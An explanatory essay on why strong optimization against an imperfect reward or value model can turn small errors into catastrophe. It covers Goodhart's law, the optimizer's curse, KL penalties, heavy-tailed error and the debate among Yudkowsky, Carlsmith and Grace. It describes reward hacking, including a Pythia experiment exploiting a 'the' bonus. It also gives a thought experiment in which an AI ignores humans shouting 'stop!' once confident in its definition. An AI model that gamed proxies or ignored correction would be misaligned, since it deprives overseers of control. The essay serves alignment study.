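# Why strong optimization can turn small errors in an AI's values into catastrophe

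## Value models, search and optimization pressure

One of the older worries in AI alignment concerns systems that use a function to score possible actions or outputs, search for one with a high score, and act on the result. The function only approximates what the designers care about. A weak search may do little harm, because it mostly returns ordinary options, which the function scores about right. A stronger search covers more options and may more often return the ones that the function most overrates. Machine-learning researchers usually treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the strongest version of the worry, a system causes a catastrophe even though its model of human values is nearly correct.

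Let $V(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ by the standard the designers care about. A value model $U$ is a function, learned or written by hand, that scores options and only approximates $V$. Its error on an option is $U(x) - V(x)$, so a positive error means the model overrates the option. The broader term "proxy" covers any measure that somebody optimizes in place of true value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

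Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized system improves at the proxy even on new cases. The problem is that the proxy does not quite match the goal.

### Where value models come from

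Some value models are rules that a person writes down, such as one point for each test that a program passes. This rule counts passed tests perfectly, so its error lies in whatever the tests leave out.

Where nobody can write the rule, engineers learn it from human comparisons, and the result is a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the number comes out higher for the answers that people chose. The standard recipe assumes that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

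$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, and training maximizes the likelihood of the choices that people actually made. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so $U - V$ has no meaning until somebody puts the two on a common scale. Training also constrains the scores only through the answers in the dataset; what the model outputs for a very different kind of answer is extrapolation.

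A third kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A value function estimates the reward still to come from a given situation $s_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \;\middle|\; s_t\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Engineers typically fit it to the returns that the system collects while acting, so its targets shift as the system's behaviour shifts. In language-model training the rewards often come from a reward model, and then the value function is an estimate of an estimate and carries both errors. (Textbooks write value functions as $V$. In the notation above they are another case of $U$.)

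### Three ways to search

Best-of-n is the simplest search. It draws $n$ options from the base distribution, meaning the options that the system would produce without any optimization against $U$, and keeps the one that $U$ scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that a particular option $y$ comes out on top. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then, if no two options tie,

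$$P(y \text{ wins}) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

because $y$ wins exactly when all $n$ draws score at or below it and at least one of them is $y$ itself.

Gradient ascent on the input works differently. It needs options that are lists of numbers, like the pixels of an image, and a value model that is differentiable. The search starts from some input and steps uphill on the score, again and again:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x U(x_t),$$

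with $\eta$ the step size. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a 2021 paper on finding good designs from past data, starts this climb at the best design in the dataset. Nothing in the plain update rule keeps $x$ near realistic inputs, and that matters because learned proxies tend to overestimate inputs unlike their training data, a problem that *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* (2024) treats as the main reason for making such proxies conservative.

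The third kind of search, reinforcement learning against a reward model, changes the system itself. The policy (the model in training) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats, often over thousands of batches. Reinforcement learning stores the result of its search in the weights, whereas best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and has to search again each time somebody uses it.

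### Measuring the pressure

Optimization pressure is how far a search moves from ordinary options towards high-scoring ones. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) between the distribution after the search, $P$, and the base distribution, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Beirami and colleagues show that if a sampler keeps redrawing until the score clears a threshold, the divergence is exactly $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the fraction of base draws that clear it. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping the top 37% of the base distribution, 3 nats to the top 5%, and 10 nats to roughly the top 1 in 22,000.

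For best-of-n the standard formula is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That gives 0 at $n = 1$, about 6 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$, the largest search Gao and colleagues ran. Once $n$ is large, each tenfold increase in $n$ adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers long used it as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved this with the help of a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ grows, the search can at best return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the same option rarely appears twice among the $n$ draws, which is typical of long answers but not of answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?"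 *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists the formula as a bound.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the divergence without changing the proxy or the true value. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising the divergence. Ten nats of best-of-n and ten nats of reinforcement learning are therefore different amounts of optimization pressure, so a figure in nats should be reported with the method used.

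Most current reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same quantity as a brake. Training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drift,

$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[U(x)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

and this problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

$$P_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, Q(x)\, e^{U(x)/\beta}.$$

The distribution $P_\beta$ multiplies each option's base probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, and the constant $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. This distribution is optimal because the objective can be written as $J(P) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $P$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $P = P_\beta$.

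A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for diverging from the base distribution, which increases optimization pressure. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring option to which the base distribution gives any probability. As $\beta$ grows, it returns to the base distribution. In between, each tilted distribution has the highest expected score possible for its divergence from the base distribution, though actual training only approximates these distributions. Some papers, such as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), use the opposite convention, in which a larger $\beta$ means stronger search.

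*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base distribution in the formula as a prior belief about what to output, and $e^{U/\beta}$ as evidence. In this interpretation, choosing a small $\beta$ means treating the value model's scores as very strong evidence, whether or not they are reliable.

### One bad option in ten thousand

Suppose a system has 10,000 equally likely options. The value model scores 9,999 of them perfectly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last option is a disaster with a true value of −100, but the value model scores it above all the others.

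By any ordinary test this is an excellent value model. Given two random options it puts them in the right order 99.98% of the time, and a tester who checks 1,000 random pairs has about an 82% chance of finding no mistake at all. The chance that best-of-n returns the disaster is $1 - 0.9999^n$, from which the rest follows by arithmetic:

| Draws ($n$) | KL by the formula (nats) | Chance of the bad option | Average true value |
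|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | −8.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 99.995% | −100 |

Every row uses the same value model, with the same average accuracy. A little search helps, since picking the best of ten ordinary options beats picking one at random. Past roughly ten draws, true value falls while the average score keeps rising, which is overoptimization as defined above.

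Tilting has the same effect, but more abruptly. If we simplify the scores so that every ordinary option gets 0 and the bad one gets 1, the bad option has a probability of 0.03% at $\beta = 1$, about 1.5% at $\beta = 0.2$, about 69% at $\beta = 0.1$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.05$. Somebody who lowered $\beta$ while watching the results would have little warning before the jump.

The 10.5 nats in the last row is an upper bound. The bad option is a single outcome with probability 1 in 10,000, so the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats. Beirami and colleagues plot a similar case with five outcomes, where the top-scored outcome has probability 1 in 10,000. The divergence stays at a plateau until $n$ nears 10,000, when the search begins to find that outcome.

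The danger in this example depends on the value model ranking the disastrous option at the very top. If the model ranked it in the middle, best-of-100 would almost never return it, and more search would make the system safer. Decision analysts call the general tendency of the top-scored option to be overrated the optimizer's curse, but this is much weaker than a tendency for that option to be disastrous. The example shows that a value model can have high average accuracy and still lead to ruin under strong search. Whether real value models rank disastrous options at the top is an empirical question.

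### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe, in this argument, means an outcome far worse than not using the system. Falling short of the best possible outcome is a much weaker complaint, and a good deal of theory measures only that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points that keep the complaints apart. The first is baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and the world carries on from its present state. Anything lower is detrimental. But a robot that knocks over a vase is also below baseline, so the definition needs a sense of scale. Orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, supplies it: the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution over histories (the one with the shortest program) that is independent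 of what people want. An expected performance $W$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$W \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 0$, the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent, and at $\eta = 1$, the agent has destroyed everything that makes the present world, and the future people would have built from it, better than an arbitrary world.

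Marklund and colleagues work through the case of a 48-by-48 grid with one randomly placed spot that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. Past human effort has left the world fairly close to the good spot, and people keep moving it closer. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable start and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path that ignores both spots gains as much on average as it loses. Another example is Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A world of a billion cells filled at random will contain no parks or houses, but it will also contain none of the designer's worst nightmares, such as a city of giant spiders, the paper's example. This is why Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible value as a reference point. Only a malicious agent would aim for it, and the concern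 in alignment is mostly with agents that pursue something else and cause harm in the process.

The Minecraft argument is informal, and "simplest" depends on the choice of programming language. The paper concedes that one could construct a language in which the best world has the shortest description, but this weakness seems tolerable. An earlier version of the definition used the value that a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The paper drops that version because it relied on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would do. This makes the definition better suited to testing whether strong optimization leads to catastrophe, since the earlier version came close to assuming the answer.

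In the 10,000-option example, suppose leaving the system off has the baseline value, 0, and the disaster has the orthogonal value, −100. A random pick and best-of-10 both do better on average than leaving the system off. Best-of-100 averages slightly below baseline. Best-of-1,000 is 0.086-catastrophic, with an expected value of −8.6, and best-of-100,000 is almost fully catastrophic. The definition uses expected value, so it assigns the same degree of catastrophe to a 1% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of 1%, which not everybody will accept.

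Experiments rarely measure either reference point. Gao and colleagues, for instance, shift their scores so that the unoptimized language model averages zero. A negative score therefore means that the model is worse than it was before optimization, but not necessarily worse than having no model.

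## The argument that strong search finds a value model's errors

In the example with 10,000 options, the value model ranked the disaster first purely by stipulation. The case for expecting something similar from real systems has five premises:

1. The value model has errors. Nobody disputes this for a model that people wrote or a machine learned, but the errors have to differ between options, since adding a constant to every score changes no choice. The errors also have to outlast whatever learning the system does before it acts.
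2. Some of the errors overrate bad options. For a bad option to win, the model must overrate it by more than the gap between its true value and the highest score that any good option gets. The worse the option, the larger this error has to be.
3. Strong search reaches those options. The system must be able to bring them about, and the search needs a way to them. For best-of-n this means a base probability that is not tiny next to $1/n$; for gradient ascent it means an uphill path from the starting point. A system that chooses among ten plans, all of them safe, fails this premise however carefully it compares them.
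4. The agent acts on what the search returns. No person who reads the plan, and no second evaluator with different faults, stops it in between. The premise also assumes that the agent decides by searching for a high score, which some researchers deny.
5. The result is catastrophic and not merely disappointing. The agent needs enough power for its choice to do great and lasting damage, and the overrated option has to be far worse than leaving the system off.

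### Two arguments by Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that small errors in values can lead to catastrophe. He claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that inherits human morality in detail shapes it. His examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it has the feelings without discovering anything. A mind that does not value subjective experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

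The essay allows that some omissions would leave part of the value intact, and claims only that more than one omission would by itself destroy all of it. It leaves most of the supporting argument to earlier posts by the same author. The examples also assume a mind that pushes its remaining values to the limit. A person who never got bored would not fill the universe with repetitions of a single experience.

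Yudkowsky's account of the search is in *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Goodhart's Curse is his name for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse from decision analysis. He argues that a powerful agent maximizing $U$ will tend to end up where $U$ exceeds $V$. This happens even if the agent has no interest in the gap, because it looks for very high scores, which are unusually likely to contain an upward error. He expects the problem to grow as the agent becomes more capable, and to be worst where the process that taught the agent its values worked poorly.

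An agent that treats $U$ as an estimate of $V$ and keeps improving it can still end up with the wrong values, Arbital argues, because it can only learn towards some target $T$ that its designers formally specified. Evidence closes the gap between $U$ and $T$ but not any gap between $T$ and $V$. Suppose the designers define human values by some reference to human brains. A young AI is unsure what the definition implies, so it listens when people tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and finds that giving people heroin satisfies it best. It now learns nothing new about $T$ from shouts of "stop!" and ignores them, so it was safe only while it was unsure what the definition implied. This is a thought experiment in which the definition is assumed to be flawed.

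### The optimizer's curse

The statistical half of Goodhart's Curse is a theorem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) is about decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, so that the errors for each option average to zero, the estimate for the recommended option will be too high on average.

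The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option with the highest true value. Then

$$U_{i^*} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_{i^*} - V_j \;\ge\; U_j - V_j.$$

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $j$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The true values alone determine which option is $j$, so its error averages to zero. The average error of the chosen option is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever noise can give some option other than $j$ the highest estimate. This holds even if the errors are not independent or normally distributed.

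The size of the effect depends on such details. In the examples that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 article, all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. This average grows slowly, reaching about 3.2 with 1,000 options.

Expected disappointment is close to its largest when the options have equal true values. If three options have true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, it shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, because the analyst picks the best option more often. The 2006 article's figures for this case are much too small because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives 0.54 standard deviations at $\Delta = 1$ instead of 0.22, and 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$ instead of 0.05. At $\Delta = 1$, the analyst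 picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by about half a standard deviation on average.

Correlation between the errors matters too. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by $a$. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by $a/2$ on average. If the errors always go in the same direction, this bias disappears. The dangerous errors in a value model are therefore the ones specific to a few options.

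The curse leads only to disappointment when all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, just not as good as it looks. Unequal noise can make the choice itself worse, as an example from Arbital shows. Five actions are worth \$10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of \$2. Five others are worth −\$20 each, with a standard deviation of \$100. Arbital says only that the agent will probably choose a bad action. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability is about 90%, so the agent gets −\$17 on average, compared with −\$5 if it picked at random. The agent does worse than chance even though its estimates are unbiased, because the options it knows least about are the most likely to get extreme estimates.

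Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a probability distribution over true values, combine it with each estimate according to how noisy that estimate is, and choose the option with the highest resulting expected value. If the distributions are right, this removes the optimizer's curse. In the example above, an agent that knew about the \$100 noise would discount the five bad actions heavily. But Ben-Haim asks where the distributions come from, and Arbital argues that if the prior or the noise estimates are badly wrong somewhere, a wide enough search can be expected to find that place.

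### Random error and unfamiliar options

The optimizer's curse covers only part of what can go wrong when somebody optimizes a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, formalize a classification that Scott Garrabrant had proposed earlier. Two of its types concern selection alone, and the argument about catastrophe needs them kept apart. (The others involve interventions that break a causal link, and agents who game the measure.)

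In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals true value plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the classification, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless in the simplest case, where $U$ and $V$ follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, because the expected true value keeps rising with the score. Arbital, crediting Garrabrant, gives this as a case where picking the highest score is still the best strategy and probably gets a very good result.

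Extremal Goodhart is different because options with extreme scores may be unlike those used to check the proxy. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. He would have been a poor basketball player because the relation between height and ability no longer holds at that height, not because of bad luck in sampling.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type further. In a change of regime, the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, as the relation between altitude and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In model insufficiency, one relation holds throughout, but the proxy is a simplification that fits only where people have looked. Their example is a low-degree polynomial that leaves out terms too small to notice in the observed range. Suppose the true value of an option $x$ is

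$$V(x) = x - 0.01x^3,$$

and that engineers, having seen only options between 0 and 1, settle on $U(x) = x$. Everywhere they have looked, the error is at most 0.01. A search that can go as far as $x = 5$ picks that option and gets a true value of 3.75, far better than anything in the data. A search that can go as far as $x = 20$ gets −60.

The polynomial has no noise, so scoring $x = 20$ a thousand times and averaging would give the same wrong answer. A prior that assumed modest random errors would not help much either. This kind of failure explains a catastrophe from a nearly correct value model much more easily than ordinary noise does, since the error can grow as fast as the search moves outward. Whether it does depends on how $U$ extrapolates, which the optimizer's curse has no bearing on.

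### How extreme the search has to be

Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the fragility of value. In his version, which he admits is imprecise, the true utility function and a slightly wrong one are correlated within a restricted set of options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, where the correlation breaks down. A maximal score on the wrong function is then no evidence of true value, so the best guess for the outcome's true value is the average over the whole set. If a random arrangement of matter and energy is worthless, the optimized world probably is too. Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use orthogonal value to mark complete catastrophe.

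Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. It also seems too strong to claim that the correlation always breaks down completely. Arbital gives the example of an AI that maximizes smiles ($U$) as a proxy for happiness ($V$). Its best option is to make molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. But a world optimized for happiness would also contain more smiles than usual, though only around $10^{-30}$ of the number possible. So a world with high $V$ also has fairly high $U$, but the world with the highest $U$ has no $V$. Arbital treats this asymmetry as a clue to when Goodhart's Curse applies, but concedes that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions convincingly.

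Carlsmith thinks it is important to the argument that the search be somewhat extreme. An AI that wants only paperclips will make little that people value even if it tries only moderately hard, but paperclips are nowhere near human values, so using them as the standard example biases the argument. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. In everyday situations it would act much like an AI with the right concepts. Extreme search is the candidate explanation for why the two would start to act differently. He leaves open how much search this would take, and for which differences in values. The argument about small errors depends on the answer, which a general appeal to powerful AI does not provide.

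Carlsmith is also unsure that the future will contain this kind of optimization. Yudkowsky's picture, as Carlsmith describes it, assumes that extreme optimization will drive the future unless civilization collapses or people coordinate very actively to prevent it. On that view, extreme optimization is what having goals looks like in a superintelligence. Carlsmith objects that this assumes a lot about the AI's goals. An AI might have no single utility function that it maximizes. Or it might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have little to gain from the rest of the galaxy. A small literature also covers systems that deliberately optimize less hard, though he wonders why anyone would prefer a less optimized world if they trusted the values guiding the optimization.

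Carlsmith doubts that a balance of power among several AIs, which many people expect to help, would be enough, though he grants that human societies work partly because nobody gets to remake the world alone. If one AI maximizes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them does people little good. A future without extreme optimization seems possible, but having many AIs would not by itself bring it about.

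### Grace's objection

If values had to match exactly, other people's values would fall short too. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that utilitarians, religious moralists and believers in strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but would build very different worlds if they each took their principles to the extreme.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, bases an objection on this variety. She argues that human values form a region rather than a point. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by some other human. Incentives can also keep agents with values in a larger surrounding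 region from doing harm, as they do with most ill-meaning people today. To predict disaster, one therefore has to show not only that alignment will be imperfect but that the error will be too large, and nobody knows how large that is.

She also disputes what Yudkowsky's examples show. Each sets one component of human value to zero, which is a large change, so the examples are weak evidence about small ones. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples makes other kinds of mistakes, as Grace illustrates with computer-generated faces. She expects the learned values to get closer to the intended ones with more data, unless training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. She also asks for a concrete description of a utility function that is disastrous yet close enough to a human one for training to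 produce it, and a slightly different concept of justice is not obviously an example.

The main reply is that closeness on ordinary options is weak evidence of closeness at the maximum. More data makes $U$ more accurate on options like those in the data, but a maximizer picks the highest-scoring option it can reach. The polynomial above was within 0.01 of the truth everywhere anyone had looked. Grace would be right if the closeness extended to every option the search can reach, because with errors of at most $\varepsilon$ throughout, the top-scoring option is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The two sides disagree about how learned values generalize to options nobody has tried.

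This reply shows that safety isn't guaranteed, but it gives no reason to expect disaster. A model can extrapolate well, and its highest-scoring option can be a good one. The reply also doesn't provide the concrete utility function that Grace asked for or answer her comparison with other humans, whose values also formed in ordinary circumstances and haven't been tested at the extremes. If having values close to ours in familiar cases isn't enough to make an AI safe, it isn't enough for a person with the same power either. But the comparison is not very reassuring, since Grace allows that a future shaped by another human's values could be a huge loss compared with one shaped by your own.

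## When random scoring errors cancel the gains from selection

Normally distributed random scoring errors cancel only part of the benefit of selection, but random errors can cancel all of it if extreme ones are common enough. In the usual model, each score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the option's true value and the error $X$ is independent of $V$, so knowing how good an option is doesn't help predict its scoring error. This assumption favors the value model because it excludes the previous section's polynomial, whose error followed a pattern, and any tendency to overrate bad options in particular.

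### Normal errors

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with mean zero. The score then has variance $\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(X)$, and its covariance with true value is $\mathrm{var}(V)$. Let

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(X)}$$

and split true value into $V = kU + R$. With this choice of $k$, the remainder $R$ has zero covariance with $U$. For jointly normal variables that implies independence, so $R$ averages zero whatever the score, and

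$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = k\,u.$$

Each extra point of score corresponds to $k$ more points of true value, however high the score is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, calls such a proxy inefficient but "not doomed".

If a noisy evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and true values have a standard deviation of 1, then $k = 1/5$. The option it scores highest out of 1,000 has an average score of 7.2, of which 5.8 is error and 1.45 is true value. A perfect evaluator would find an option worth 3.24 on average. With ten options, the noisy evaluator gets 0.69 and the perfect one 1.54, and with a million they get 2.17 and 4.86. The noisy evaluator gets 55% less true value than the perfect one however many options they search, but its expected true value still rises as it searches more.

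El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero among the top scorers. This is harmless here because true value keeps rising as the correlation vanishes, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. A weak correlation among the top scorers therefore doesn't prove that selection has gone too far.

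### Heavier tails

A small example shows how much depends on the shape of the error. Half of all options are good ($V = 1$) and half are bad ($V = 0$), and the search keeps only options that score above a threshold $t$. A good option needs an error above $t - 1$ to get through, and a bad one needs an error above $t$. The share of good options among the survivors is therefore

$$\frac{P(X > t-1)}{P(X > t-1) + P(X > t)}.$$

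The table shows this calculation for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error with $P(X > x) = 1/(1+x)^3$.

| Threshold $t$ | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 50.7% |

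The effect of selection depends on how much rarer an error of $t$ is than an error of $t - 1$. Under the normal distribution, it is about 15,000 times rarer at $t = 10$, so nearly every option that passes the threshold is good. Under the exponential distribution, it is 2.7 times rarer at every threshold, so further selection changes nothing. Under the power law, it is 1.33 times rarer at $t = 10$ and only 1.03 times rarer at $t = 100$, so being good hardly helps an option that needs such a large error anyway.

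El-Mhamdi and Hoang named the last two patterns. Under a weak Goodhart's law, further optimization is useless, and under a strong one it is harmful. For a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, they prove that exponential error produces a plateau. With power-law error, true value rises, then drops sharply and ends up at the average of unselected options. If both true value and error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. If true value does, extreme scores mostly reflect true value and the score becomes an excellent proxy. In their cases where error is independent of true value, optimization is harmful only if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true value.

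In the harmful range, a higher score is evidence that an option is worse. The larger a power-law error must be to clear a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. In the example above, bad options need larger errors than good ones to clear a threshold of 10, so the bad options that clear it have an average score of 15.5, compared with 15.0 for the good ones.

### Why true value returns to its average

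Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if $e^{sx} P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The theorem asks for slightly more: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it should almost always be because one of them is huge. It also requires that the tail of $V$ be lighter than the tail of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Then, for independent $V$ and $X$ and a finite average true value,

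$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The proof covers each way an option could clear a very high threshold. If its true value is ordinary, the error has to supply nearly everything. The tail of $X$ is so flat at that height that an option slightly above average has almost the same chance as one slightly below, so the distribution of ordinary true values keeps its shape. Terrible options are rare to begin with and need an even larger error. An option could also combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, but under heavy tails one enormous error is more likely than two large contributions at once. Options good enough to clear the threshold almost unaided are too rare to matter, because the tail of $V$ is so light. That leaves only the ordinary options, and their average true value is the same as the average before selection.

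Kwa and colleagues also prove that harder selection raises expected true value without limit if $V$ has no upper bound and the tail of $X$ falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does.

They also simulated best-of-$n$ for $n$ up to 65,536. True value had a standard deviation of 2 and the error usually had one of 1, so the correlation between score and true value was about 0.89. With normal error, the true value of the selected sample kept rising as $n$ grew. With log-normal or Student-$t$ errors, which are both heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell, and in five of six combinations the fall began around $n = 100$ or 1,000. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably raised true value.

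Correlation alone does not determine where the turning point lies, so a rule of thumb in El-Mhamdi and Hoang can mislead. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 it can be counterproductive to keep less than the top 49% of options. In the simulations, with nearly the same correlation, keeping the top 1% was still useful. Their rule reflects a case where true value is bounded and the error follows a power law. In another of their examples, where true value also has a power-law tail, the harm starts only near the top one in four million.

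### High scores at almost no divergence

A KL penalty may fail to restrain the search when scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, policies exist with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution.

Suppose the base policy's scores exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for all $x \ge 1$, and so average 1.5. The base policy then scores above a million once in $10^{18}$ outputs. A second policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, but otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average score of about 16.5. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the base policy's scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

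In general, raising the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c}{t\,P(U > t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. The penalized objective then has no maximum. The tilted distribution, which solved the problem exactly in the first section, does not exist, since its normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite.

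If $V$ is light-tailed, true value gains almost nothing from this, because a tiny divergence can shift its average only a little, as with the normal scores above. This part of the argument does not need independence. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result, adds that there is no such guarantee if $V$ is heavy-tailed, and its average could go to minus infinity. It also points out that such a policy would be hard to catch. In the example, somebody who read 1,000 outputs would have a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

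The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, score and divergence are more likely to both grow, and true value may grow too. They expect trouble mainly when engineers hold the divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, giving up quality elsewhere to do so.

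To see whether training could produce this pattern, the researchers treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to make a proxy reward. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on the proxy with a target divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it was full of "the"s, and the proxy reward passed a billion. As the paper notes, clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

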